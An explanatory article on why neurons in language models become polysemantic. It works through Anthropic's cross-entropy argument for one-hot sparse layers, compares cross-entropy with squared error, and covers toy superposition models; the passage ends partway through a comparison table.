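# Why prediction-loss training gives neurons several meanings, even in sparse architectures

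## Neurons, features and superposition

Polysemanticity is the tendency of a single neuron in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. It matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network by working out what its parts do and how they combine. If every neuron stood for one thing, researchers could list what a network represents by examining its neurons one at a time. Early attempts to do this with language models mostly failed because so many neurons had no single description. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents more things than it has neurons, and one obvious fix was to design networks without it. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic argued that this fix cannot fully work, because the usual training loss can be lower when one neuron covers several things, even where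 superposition is impossible.

### Neurons and the training loss

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, and each block in a stack adds to that vector in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons and works on one position at a time.

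A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. ReLU, a simple and common one, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights turns the activations of all the neurons back into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In symbols, the activations are h = ReLU(W_in x + b), and the layer adds W_out h. The incoming weights determine when a neuron fires, and the outgoing weights determine how its firing affects the prediction.

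Training adjusts all these weights to lower a single number, the loss. For language models the main loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the correct token probability 0.8 in one place and 0.1 in another, the two losses are −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, and their average is about 1.26. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the loss at that token by 0.69, while raising the 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce it by only 0.12. When the preceding text leaves two tokens equally likely, the model does best by giving each a probability of one half, for an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

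Many small-scale experiments instead use mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between a network's output and its target. MSE and cross-entropy differ greatly for bad predictions. If the target is 1, an output of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81, and an output of 0.01 has an only slightly larger error of 0.98. If the network assigns those probabilities to the right token, the cross-entropy losses are 2.30 and 4.61, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

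### Features, and neurons with several of them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or could usefully represent, such as "text in Korean". This definition is loose, but nobody has a much tighter one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. Any function of the input could count as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Features could be the properties that humans understand, but a network may use properties that no human has noticed yet. They tentatively chose a third definition, which they admit is slightly circular, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

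A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studies a very small language model, with one attention block followed by one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In an older example, a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

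Whether a neuron's meanings are "unrelated" is a judgement that depends on which features one has in mind. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with small codes for coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a code could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination, such as "red square", or eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. Every neuron in both codes is monosemantic, but with respect to different lists of features. A linear test for "red" would also succeed on the sixteen-neuron code, although that code does not represent red as a separate feature.

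The classic examples of neurons with several meanings are disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread their early evidence, in an essay quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. He says the cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using the learned features meant to replace them.

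### Three ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) lists several other causes of polysemanticity because people often treat the two words as synonyms. Three very small layers show the most relevant differences. The table lists their activations when one feature is present alone at strength 1.

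| Layer | A alone | B alone | C alone | Can later layers separate the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, rotated directions | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | no C | Yes, in any mixture |
| Two neurons, superposition | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes, if only one is present at a time |
| One neuron, ambiguous grouping | 1 | 1 | no C | No |

In the first layer each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. Yet there are only two features for two neurons, and their directions are at right angles. If A is present at strength a and B at strength b, the activations are a + b and a − b. Half their sum gives back a, and half their difference gives back b. Nothing is lost. A researcher only has to look along the right directions instead of along the neurons. (The example needs an activation function that lets negative values through, which ReLU does not.)

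Chan gives an example of the same kind that does use ReLU. A small network can naturally multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Some of its neurons will then fire when either x or y is large. They look polysemantic to anyone who varies x and y one at a time, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. Chan concedes that one could call x + y and x − y the real features. He also doubts that this kind of rotation explains the most obvious cases in language models, where a neuron fires strongly for unrelated things.

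The second layer has three features and two neurons, so at least one neuron has to represent more than one feature. Superposition therefore always implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse, as Nanda notes in a glossary that Chan quotes. The first neuron responds to both A and C, and the second neuron's activation shows which one is present. But if A and B occur together, the activations are (1, 1), the same as for C alone, so the code works well only when features rarely occur together. Some of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned a similar binary code when the training data met that condition. Larger layers have far more room for features, because although a space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Features along these nearly perpendicular directions disturb each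 other slightly, which researchers call interference.

In the third layer, the single neuron fires equally for A and for B, and nothing else in the layer distinguishes them. Bricken and colleagues describe features like these as represented "ambiguously", so we can call this arrangement ambiguous grouping. It is not superposition, because A and B share one combination of neurons instead of each having their own. If the neuron fired at strength 1 for A and 2 for B, a later layer could use the strength to tell them apart, and the grouping would no longer be fully ambiguous.

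In this third case, the result of the formal test in *Toy Models of Superposition* depends on how the features are counted. The test uses a matrix W whose columns are the directions of the represented features, and the representation is in superposition exactly when WᵀW is not invertible. If A and B are counted separately, W has two identical columns, so WᵀW is not invertible and the result is superposition. If W instead has one column for "A or B", the single thing that the layer does represent, the result is no superposition. The second way of counting fits Bricken and colleagues' usage, since they define superposition by features that each have their own combination of neurons.

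These causes differ in how easily they can be undone. A change of coordinates undoes a rotation. Superposition is harder to undo, but if features are rare enough, a method that searches for a few active directions among many can often recover them. No method that uses only the layer's activations can undo an ambiguous grouping, because those activations don't contain the distinction between A and B. A transformer may still preserve that distinction elsewhere, since the residual stream also carries information past the MLP layer. A list of what one neuron responds to, like the list with citations and Korean text, is not enough to identify which cause is at work.

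### Why neurons might line up with features at all

It is not obvious that a neuron should mean anything in particular. Suppose part of a network is purely linear, with one matrix A producing the activations h = Ax and a second matrix B producing the output y = Bh. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ can change the activations, which become Mh, but not the output, since BM⁻¹MAx = BAx. Any loss that depends only on the outputs, such as cross-entropy or MSE, is therefore the same whether or not features lie on single coordinates. Similarly, the output of Elhage and colleagues' simplest toy network depends on its weights W only through WᵀW, so replacing W with OW, where O is a rotation, leaves the output unchanged.

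An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes the freedom to rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation afterwards without changing the result. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinates differ from all other directions, and many reserve the word "neuron" for these coordinates. According to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a transformer's MLP activations have a privileged basis, while its token embeddings, residual stream and attention vectors do not.

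A privileged basis only makes it possible for features to line up with neurons. Whether they do depends on which arrangement gives the lower loss and whether training finds it. The activation function makes some internal arrangements behave differently from others, and the loss determines which are better. A term in the loss can also break the symmetry without any activation function. For example, an L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations, times a constant, to the loss. The activations (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the activation lies along one coordinate.

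At least one further cause belongs to neither side. A few coordinates of the residual stream carry extremely large values, although in theory no coordinate should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the reason in a model with 200 million parameters. They modified its normalisation step so that the model should work equally well in any rotated coordinates, and the large values remained. They then rotated the trained model at random, and its test loss barely changed, so the function the model had learned did not depend on those coordinates. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), because it rescales each coordinate of the update separately, but they did not consider the question settled. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in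 transformer*, adds a theoretical reason to suspect Adam. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent yields the same network as without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one.

### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" means that most entries in some list are zero, and in this subject three different lists are in play.

- **Feature sparsity** is a fact about the data: each feature is present in few inputs. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example. Language models know of several of them, though their names presumably make up fewer than one in a million tokens.
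- **Activation sparsity** is a fact about the network: few neurons are active on any one input. A TopK rule enforces it by keeping the K largest activations in a layer and setting the rest to zero. The extreme is a one-hot layer, in which exactly one neuron is active at a time.
- **Weight sparsity** is also a fact about the network: most of its connection weights are zero, so each neuron reads from few places and writes to few places.

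None of these guarantees another, and none guarantees monosemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron fires for four unrelated features, each present in one token out of 10,000, and no two ever occur together. The neuron's activity is very sparse, at 0.04 percent of tokens, but it still has four meanings.

It also matters whether the pressure towards sparsity comes from the architecture or the objective. The architecture is the computation that the network carries out, including its activation function, any TopK rule, and any division into experts (blocks of neurons that switch on only for some inputs). The objective is the quantity that training minimises, which is the main loss plus any penalties. A TopK rule and an L1 penalty can both make activations sparse, but the TopK rule is part of the architecture and the L1 penalty is part of the objective. Initialisation (the random starting weights),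 the learning rate and the choice of optimizer belong to neither, although they can affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

### The 2022 proposal

*Toy Models of Superposition* ends with three strategies for dealing with superposition. The first is to create models without it. The second is to take an ordinary model and find the directions its features occupy. Researchers now often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions. The third is a hybrid that changes the model's architecture or objective to make those directions easier to find afterwards.

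The first approach was attractive because features would correspond to neurons, so listing the neurons would list the features, and training itself would discourage interference. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the activations was enough to remove superposition, but it raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that something similar could work in real networks but would greatly reduce performance, because a model with n neurons in superposition probably performs as well as a considerably larger monosemantic one. Even a weak model without superposition would have been useful for their research, because they could use it to see what the features are.

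They also saw how this drawback might shrink. The real limit on a model is computation, and an inactive neuron need not use any. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the neurons run on each input, so the model can have several times more neurons for a similar amount of computation. In the ideal case, where only active neurons use computation, one could split a neuron that fires for A and for B into two dedicated neurons without using more computation, so superposition would have little benefit.

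The argument assumes there are always enough neurons to split. A real layer has a fixed number of neurons, and language has a great many rare features, so even a very sparse layer may have fewer neurons than useful features. Each neuron must then either ignore some features or cover several at once. Elhage and colleagues had asked what the drawbacks of removing superposition would be, but not whether each remaining neuron would have one meaning. That depends on which option gives the lower loss.

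## The argument from cross-entropy loss

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition before they settled on sparse autoencoders. They expected the main drawback to be a high loss, but after significant work they concluded that the approach has a more basic problem because neurons stay polysemantic even without superposition.

### One neuron and four features

Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Feature A is always followed by token a, B by b, C by c and D by d. The model's only information about the input is one neuron, which is either on or off. It can predict one set of token probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off.

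If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts token a with certainty whenever the neuron is on, and its loss there is zero. When the neuron is off, b, c and d are equally likely, so the model does best by giving each a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.824. If the neuron instead fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. (With no neuron, it would be ln 4 ≈ 1.386.) The neuron with two meanings therefore gives the lower loss. This is an ambiguous grouping and involves no superposition.

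A neuron that fires only for A identifies the feature with certainty when it fires, yet it has a higher loss than a neuron that fires for two equally likely features, because of the inputs on which it is off. Two states cannot separate four features, so some confusion is unavoidable, and the neuron that fires only for A leaves all of it in the "off" state, which covers B, C and D. A neuron that fired for B, C and D would have the same loss of 0.824, because the model can attach any probabilities to either state, so the loss depends only on how the neuron divides the features into two groups.

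### The loss as an entropy

The calculations below are not in Bricken and colleagues' text, but they use the same set-up as this example, in which every feature has its own token.

The entropy of a random quantity, H = −Σ p ln p, is the lowest cross-entropy loss that anyone can achieve when guessing it without further information. Call the next token T and the neuron's state Z. The best possible model outputs the true probabilities of the tokens given the neuron's state, so its loss is the entropy of T that remains once Z is known. This equals H(T) minus the information that Z carries about T. Here the token reveals which feature was present, and the feature fixes the neuron's state, so everything that varies in Z is information about T. Therefore

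loss = H(T) − H(Z).

The first term depends only on the data, so the neuron with the highest entropy gives the lowest loss. A neuron that fires on a fraction p of inputs has entropy −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is greatest when p is one half. In the example, a neuron that fires a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.562, and one that fires half the time has 0.693. Subtracting these from ln 4 gives the two losses.

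The difference is much larger when features are rare. If each feature occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a neuron dedicated to one feature lowers the loss by only about 0.001, while a neuron that fires for 5,000 features lowers it by 0.693.

### Layers in which one neuron fires at a time

A real layer has many neurons, so others could represent B, C and D. Bricken and colleagues reply briefly that, in a one-hot layer, one can take whichever neuron is firing and ask the same question about the inputs on which it fires. Doing the calculation for a whole layer shows exactly when the answer stays the same.

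A one-hot layer of k on-off neurons has k possible states, one for each neuron. (A single on-off neuron has two states, so it behaves like a one-hot layer with k = 2.) Suppose the layer has to represent n equally likely features. If a neuron covers m of them, the model gives the right token a probability of 1/m whenever that neuron fires, and those inputs add (m/n) ln m to the loss. Dividing the features evenly among the neurons gives a total loss of ln(n/k). Assigning one feature to each of k − 1 neurons and the rest to the last neuron gives a total loss of ((n−k+1)/n) ln(n−k+1). The table compares these options for 1,000 features. Its last column shows the squared error, which is the same for both.

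| Neurons | Cross-entropy, features spread evenly | Cross-entropy, all but one neuron pure | Squared error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.61 | 6.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 6.13 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 3.11 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the layer, the loss would be ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. Using 99 pure neurons and one catch-all neuron reduces it by 0.78, while giving each of the 100 neurons ten meanings reduces it by 4.61. The second arrangement does better because moving a feature from the catch-all neuron to a pure one lowers the loss overall. The pure neuron then has two meanings, which adds 0.0014 to the loss, but the catch-all neuron has 900 meanings instead of 901, which subtracts 0.0078.

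The difference disappears when there are at least as many neurons as features, since each feature can then have its own neuron and the loss is zero. It shrinks well before that point. With 900 neurons and 1,000 features, the best arrangement has 100 neurons with two features each and 800 with only one, so 89 percent of the neurons are monosemantic.

The best arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs. If a feature occurs about half the time, firing for that feature is ideal for a single on-off neuron, so the best neuron may have one meaning. In the best one-hot layer of k neurons, any feature with a frequency of at least 1/k has a neuron to itself. If it shared a neuron, some other neuron would fire less often than the feature occurs. Moving the features that share its neuron to the less active one would make the firing rates more even and reduce the loss.

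A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If 1,000 features followed this pattern in a one-hot layer of 100 neurons, the 20 most common features would each get their own neuron, and the other 980 would share the remaining 80. A researcher who checked only the most common features would find that each had its own neuron.

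### The same calculation with squared error

With MSE on the same task, the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, and the loss for each input is the sum of the squared differences over all tokens. The loss is lowest when a neuron that covers m equally likely features outputs 1/m for each of their tokens. The squared error is then (1 − 1/m)² for the correct token plus (m − 1)/m² for the others, which comes to 1 − 1/m. Inputs with these features make up m/n of the data, so they contribute (m − 1)/n to the average loss, and the total over all k neurons is (n − k)/n.

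Every division of the features into k groups has the same squared error, whatever the sizes of the groups, so MSE gives no reason to prefer pure neurons or mixed ones. In the original example, the neuron for A and the neuron for A and B both give a squared error of 0.5. Cross-entropy differs from MSE because it penalizes very bad predictions much more heavily. A catch-all neuron with 901 meanings gives the right token a probability of only 1/901. Its cross-entropy is 6.80, about three times that of a neuron with ten meanings. Its squared error is 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the neuron with ten meanings.

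When the features are not equally common, the neuron that minimises one loss may not minimise the other. Suppose A, B, C and D occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One on-off neuron can divide them in seven ways.

| Neuron fires for | Share of inputs | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.607 | **0.367** |
| B | 0.3 | 0.669 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.779 | 0.475 |
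| D | 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.578 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.669 | 0.476 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.417 |
| A and D | 0.5 | **0.587** | 0.400 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron fires for A and D, because it is then on exactly half the time, whereas squared error is lowest when it fires for A alone. The entropy and Gini criteria for splitting data in decision trees differ in the same way. The mixed neuron's advantage under cross-entropy is only 0.020 here, compared with 0.131 when all four features were equally common. A difference that small might not determine the result of a real training run.

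These results agree with Bricken and colleagues, who write that models trained on MSE may reach the same loss with monosemantic and polysemantic representations, and that the monosemantic solution may be better for some distributions of feature importance. They add that such ties appeared in an earlier toy experiment but seemed to be specific to its task. This matters for their method because they train sparse autoencoders with MSE. If that loss also rewarded ambiguous groupings, the learned features could be as polysemantic as the neurons they were supposed to replace.

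However, experiments on small networks show that MSE does not prevent superposition. The calculation above concerns a one-hot layer, where superposition is already impossible.

A penalty on activity can also reverse the ranking. With four equally common features and a penalty λ added to the cross-entropy each time the neuron fires, the average loss is 0.824 + λ/4 for the neuron for A and 0.693 + λ/2 for the neuron for A and B. If λ is between about 0.52 and 2.25, the neuron for A alone is best, and above that range never firing is best. The penalty can change the ranking because a single neuron incurs no penalty when it is off. In a one-hot layer, some neuron fires on every input, so the penalty is the same for every arrangement and doesn't affect the ranking.

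### What changes when neurons can fire together

Two on-off neurons that can fire independently have four joint states, one for each of the features A, B, C and D. If the first neuron fires for A and B, and the second for A and C, then A turns on both neurons, B only the first, C only the second, and D neither.

The next layer can decode this with simple weights. A language model computes a number for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose each neuron adds 3 to the logits of tokens that match its state and subtracts 3 from the others. When A is present, the logit is 6 for token a, 0 for tokens b and c, and −6 for token d, so the loss is about 0.005. Under the one-hot rule, the same two neurons would have only two states, and the loss would be at least 0.693.

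Both neurons still fire for two features each, but this is now superposition, similar to the binary codes in some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. The one-hot rule excludes such codes, which makes it a clean test of whether polysemanticity can exist without superposition. But it also gives up nearly all of the layer's capacity, since a hundred neurons have only 100 states under the rule, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ if each could turn on or off independently.

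Superposition returns if the one-hot constraint is relaxed even slightly. If exactly two of 100 neurons fire on each input, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so each of 1,000 features can have its own pair. Each neuron then belongs to 20 of the assigned pairs. If every neuron adds 10 to the logits of its 20 tokens, the correct token gets a logit of 20, the 38 tokens that share one neuron with it get 10, and the rest get zero. The loss falls from 2.30 to about 0.002, while the number of meanings per neuron rises from 10 to 20. Only 2 percent of neurons are active, which is extreme sparsity by any normal standard, yet the neurons are more polysemantic than in the one-hot layer.

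### The loss or the shortage of neurons

All of these examples have fewer neurons, or fewer states, than features. One could reasonably say that this shortage is the real cause of polysemanticity and that cross-entropy has little to do with it. A network with enough neurons would not need to group features, whichever loss it used.

An experiment by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (October 2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, gives this objection some support. They began with a small language model whose neurons were much clearer than usual because of a TopK rule. They then trained a new layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the model's MLP layers, which had 8,192 neurons. The new layer was trained only on MSE, with no sparsity rule and no next-token loss, and its neurons became polysemantic. About 150 of the original neurons were needed to account for 80 percent of a typical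 new neuron's association with the old layer. For one new neuron, the four most influential original neurons fired on the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each led to a different kind of prediction.

So a shortage of neurons can produce polysemanticity without cross-entropy. But superposition was possible in the compressed layer and seems to have occurred, since each original neuron was spread over roughly 20 new ones. The experiment does not show whether MSE would produce polysemantic neurons in a one-hot layer, where the calculation above gives mixed neurons no advantage.

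A shortage of neurons means that the layer cannot distinguish every feature. The loss then determines whether it is better to distinguish a few features perfectly and lump the rest together, or to spread the confusion more evenly. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as allocating a limited resource, which it calls capacity. In its theory, features share neurons only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever of them received it. In the one-hot calculations, cross-entropy produces a similar balance. Separating a feature from a large group reduces the loss more than separating it from a small one, so the best groups are similar in size. Under MSE, each additional group reduces the loss by 1/n, whatever the group sizes.

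Polysemanticity can also arise without a shortage of neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons acquired several meanings incidentally, because of sparse regularisation or noise. The argument from cross-entropy is therefore one of several explanations, and finding a polysemantic neuron in a sparse model does not confirm it.

Adding enough neurons might end the shortage, but nobody knows how many that would take. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 131,072 learned features on the activations of a single layer of 512 neurons. Larger autoencoders kept finding rarer features, and the researchers thought more remained. However, adding neurons can help before every feature has its own, since the layer with 900 neurons for 1,000 features was already mostly monosemantic.

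### Features that overlap or predict similar tokens

The four-feature example assumes that features never occur together, but in real text they often do. For example, a passage can be in Korean and also be part of a citation. A one-hot layer has to represent that combination with one neuron.

This makes the one-hot rule more restrictive than it first appears. Suppose the earlier code for coloured shapes has four colours and four shapes, and each of the 16 combinations predicts a different token. If one colour neuron and one shape neuron can fire together, eight monosemantic neurons are enough for a loss near zero, whereas a one-hot layer needs 16. With only eight one-hot neurons, each has to cover two combinations, such as "red square or blue circle", and the loss is at least ln 2.

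In this case the sparsity rule causes the ambiguity, and allowing a second neuron to fire removes it. The one-hot layer is the limit of activation sparsity, but it may not be the architecture most favourable to monosemantic neurons, so its failure does not show that every less sparse layer must fail too. Less sparse layers can use superposition, which is a separate problem.

A second assumption is that each feature predicts a different token. Suppose instead that A makes the first of two tokens 60 percent likely and the second 40 percent likely, and that B reverses these numbers. C and D do the same for another two tokens. All four features are equally common. The simple entropy formula no longer applies, because the token does not reveal which feature was present, but one can calculate the losses directly:

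- If the neuron fires for A and B, the loss is 0.693. A model that always knew the exact feature would do only slightly better, at 0.673.
- If it fires for A alone, the loss is 1.160.
- If it fires for A and C, which predict unrelated tokens, the loss is 1.366.

Here a neuron with one meaning does better than one with two unrelated meanings. The best neuron covers two features that predict nearly the same thing, and most researchers would probably say it has a single, broader meaning.

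This limitation is serious because real features do share predictions. Bricken and colleagues found three learned features for text in base64, a way of writing binary data with ordinary characters, and all three predict largely the same tokens. An autoencoder with only 512 learned features had a single feature for all base64 text. A neuron that combined the three would strictly count as covering several features, but it would be easy to describe. Cross-entropy rewards neurons for covering more features, but this alone does not make them uninterpretable.

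The argument can still hold if there are more clusters of similar features than neurons. One can then treat each cluster as a single feature and repeat the calculation, and some neurons will have to cover clusters that have little in common. Clusters seem likely to outnumber neurons in a small layer trained on varied text, such as citations, Korean and computer code. It is harder to say whether they do in a very wide layer.

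### Information outside the neuron

The neuron in the original example is also the model's only source of information. In a transformer, later layers also receive the rest of the residual stream, so they may be able to tell which meaning an ambiguous neuron has for a given input.

Other parts of the network can help identify the feature, but this does not make a pure neuron better. Suppose another part indicates whether the feature belongs to {A, C} or to {B, D}. A neuron that fires for A and B then completes the identification, and the loss can be close to zero. A neuron that fires only for A distinguishes A from C but cannot distinguish B from D, so the loss is at least (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.347. The outside information therefore increases the mixed neuron's advantage from 0.131 to 0.347. If the other signal separates {A, B} from {C, D} instead, a neuron that fires for A and B adds nothing, but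 one that fires for A and C again brings the loss close to zero.

The neuron is then no longer ambiguous within the network, but it is still ambiguous to a researcher who looks only at that neuron. To understand what it contributes, the researcher would need to know what information reaches the later layers by other routes.

The example also requires the neuron to be either on or off, whereas a ReLU neuron can fire at different strengths. One neuron could respond to all four features and show which one is present by firing at strength 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. If token number i gets the logit 10(i × s − i²/2), where s is the strength, then the correct token's logit is always 5 higher than the next highest, and the average loss is only about 0.01. A one-hot rule allows this solution if it restricts how many neurons fire but not how strongly they fire.

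Real networks might not be able to set the strengths precisely enough to rely on such a code for many features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports a related finding by Anthropic researchers in January 2024 that forcing a one-layer transformer's activations to be sparse can lead it to represent features non-linearly. A code based on strength would be one such representation, though the post attributes the effect to a mechanism involving the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

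### Anthropic's experiments and conclusion

The argument followed experiments in which Bricken and colleagues tried several times to train models with sparse activations, going as far as one-hot activations. According to their author contributions statement, Brian Chen produced models whose neurons typically fired alone, showed that these neurons were still polysemantic, and then devised the four-feature example.

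That order gives the argument some credibility, since the argument explains something the researchers saw in trained models. But they report no numbers for the one-hot runs, such as the models' sizes and losses, how many neurons anyone examined, or what share of those neurons had unrelated meanings. Elsewhere in the paper, a researcher scores the autoencoder's features by hand on a scale with a maximum of 14. Scores for the one-hot neurons on the same scale would have made a very informative comparison.

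The reported results also do not isolate the cause. One could test the explanation directly by training matching one-hot models with cross-entropy and with MSE, or by keeping the loss the same and varying the number of neurons. One could also check whether features that share a neuron predict similar tokens. Without such tests, we cannot tell whether the mixed neurons result from a shortage of neurons, the one-hot rule's poor fit with overlapping features, or the particular solution that training happened to reach.

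Bricken and colleagues conclude from the example and the experiments that models trained on cross-entropy loss will generally represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer features monosemantically. Language models are trained on this loss, so the researchers do not believe that changing the architecture can produce "fully monosemantic language models".

If a layer has fewer neurons than there are distinct things worth predicting, cross-entropy rewards some sharing of neurons, and activation sparsity alone does not remove that reward. I expect this to hold for any language model of practical size. But the argument doesn't show how many neurons will have several meanings, and the same arithmetic allows for layers in which most neurons have one. It also doesn't show how much a different architecture could improve on an ordinary one.

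Later papers have done little to settle this. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* repeats the conclusion but gives a different reason, that a purely monosemantic model would have an "unmanageable loss". This is closer to what Bricken and colleagues first expected than to their eventual argument that sparse models fail to become monosemantic. Korznikov and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for its work on polysemanticity and autoencoders but do not discuss its argument against sparse architectures, although their own TopK language model bears directly on it.

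Researchers also disagree about how many neurons in ordinary models are mixed. In the essay that thezvi quotes, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. If that is roughly right, a model trained in the usual way can have mostly single-purpose neurons without any sparsity rule, and the reward for sharing must be weaker in practice than the four-feature example suggests.

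## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

The calculations above start from a list of features, which nobody has for a language model. Experimenters therefore train small networks on artificial inputs generated from a fixed set of features, choosing how often each feature occurs and how much it matters. They can then switch on one feature at a time to see which neurons respond, and repeat the training with one thing changed, such as the number of neurons.

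The results depend on the assumptions built into the data. Most of these experiments treat each feature as a single number that varies independently of the others, and train the network to reproduce those numbers. Text may not be like that. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent some quantities along curved surfaces and some concepts in several dimensions. Experiments with planted features can show that a mechanism exists and what conditions it needs, but not how many features language has, how rare those features are, or how often the mechanism operates in a language model. Elhage and colleagues say of their toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

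### How squared error produces superposition

The basic network in *Toy Models of Superposition* receives a vector x with n entries, one for each feature. Each entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the n entries into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

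The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed vector, and b is a list of constants called biases. The loss is a weighted squared error, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters assigned to feature i.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it represents depends on how often they occur. When all five are always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each is absent 80 percent of the time, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

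The reason is easiest to see by first removing the ReLU. The loss then behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum measures what the network loses by leaving features out, and a feature's term falls to zero once its direction has length 1. The second sum measures interference, which appears whenever two directions overlap. Without a ReLU, squeezing in an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it adds to the second. The best linear network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the others.

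The ReLU removes much of the interference. When only feature i is present, at strength 1, the output for feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ), which should be zero. If the two features' directions have a negative overlap, the ReLU makes the output exactly zero. If the overlap is slightly positive, a slightly negative bias has the same effect, although it also weakens the output when feature j is present. The unavoidable errors come mostly from inputs in which several features occur together.

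A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows how rarity matters. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could dedicate its dimension to the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Its loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Or it could use W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network then reproduces a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the total squared error averages 1/3. Both occur with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

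| Probability that each feature is present | Loss if one feature has the dimension to itself | Loss if both share it in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
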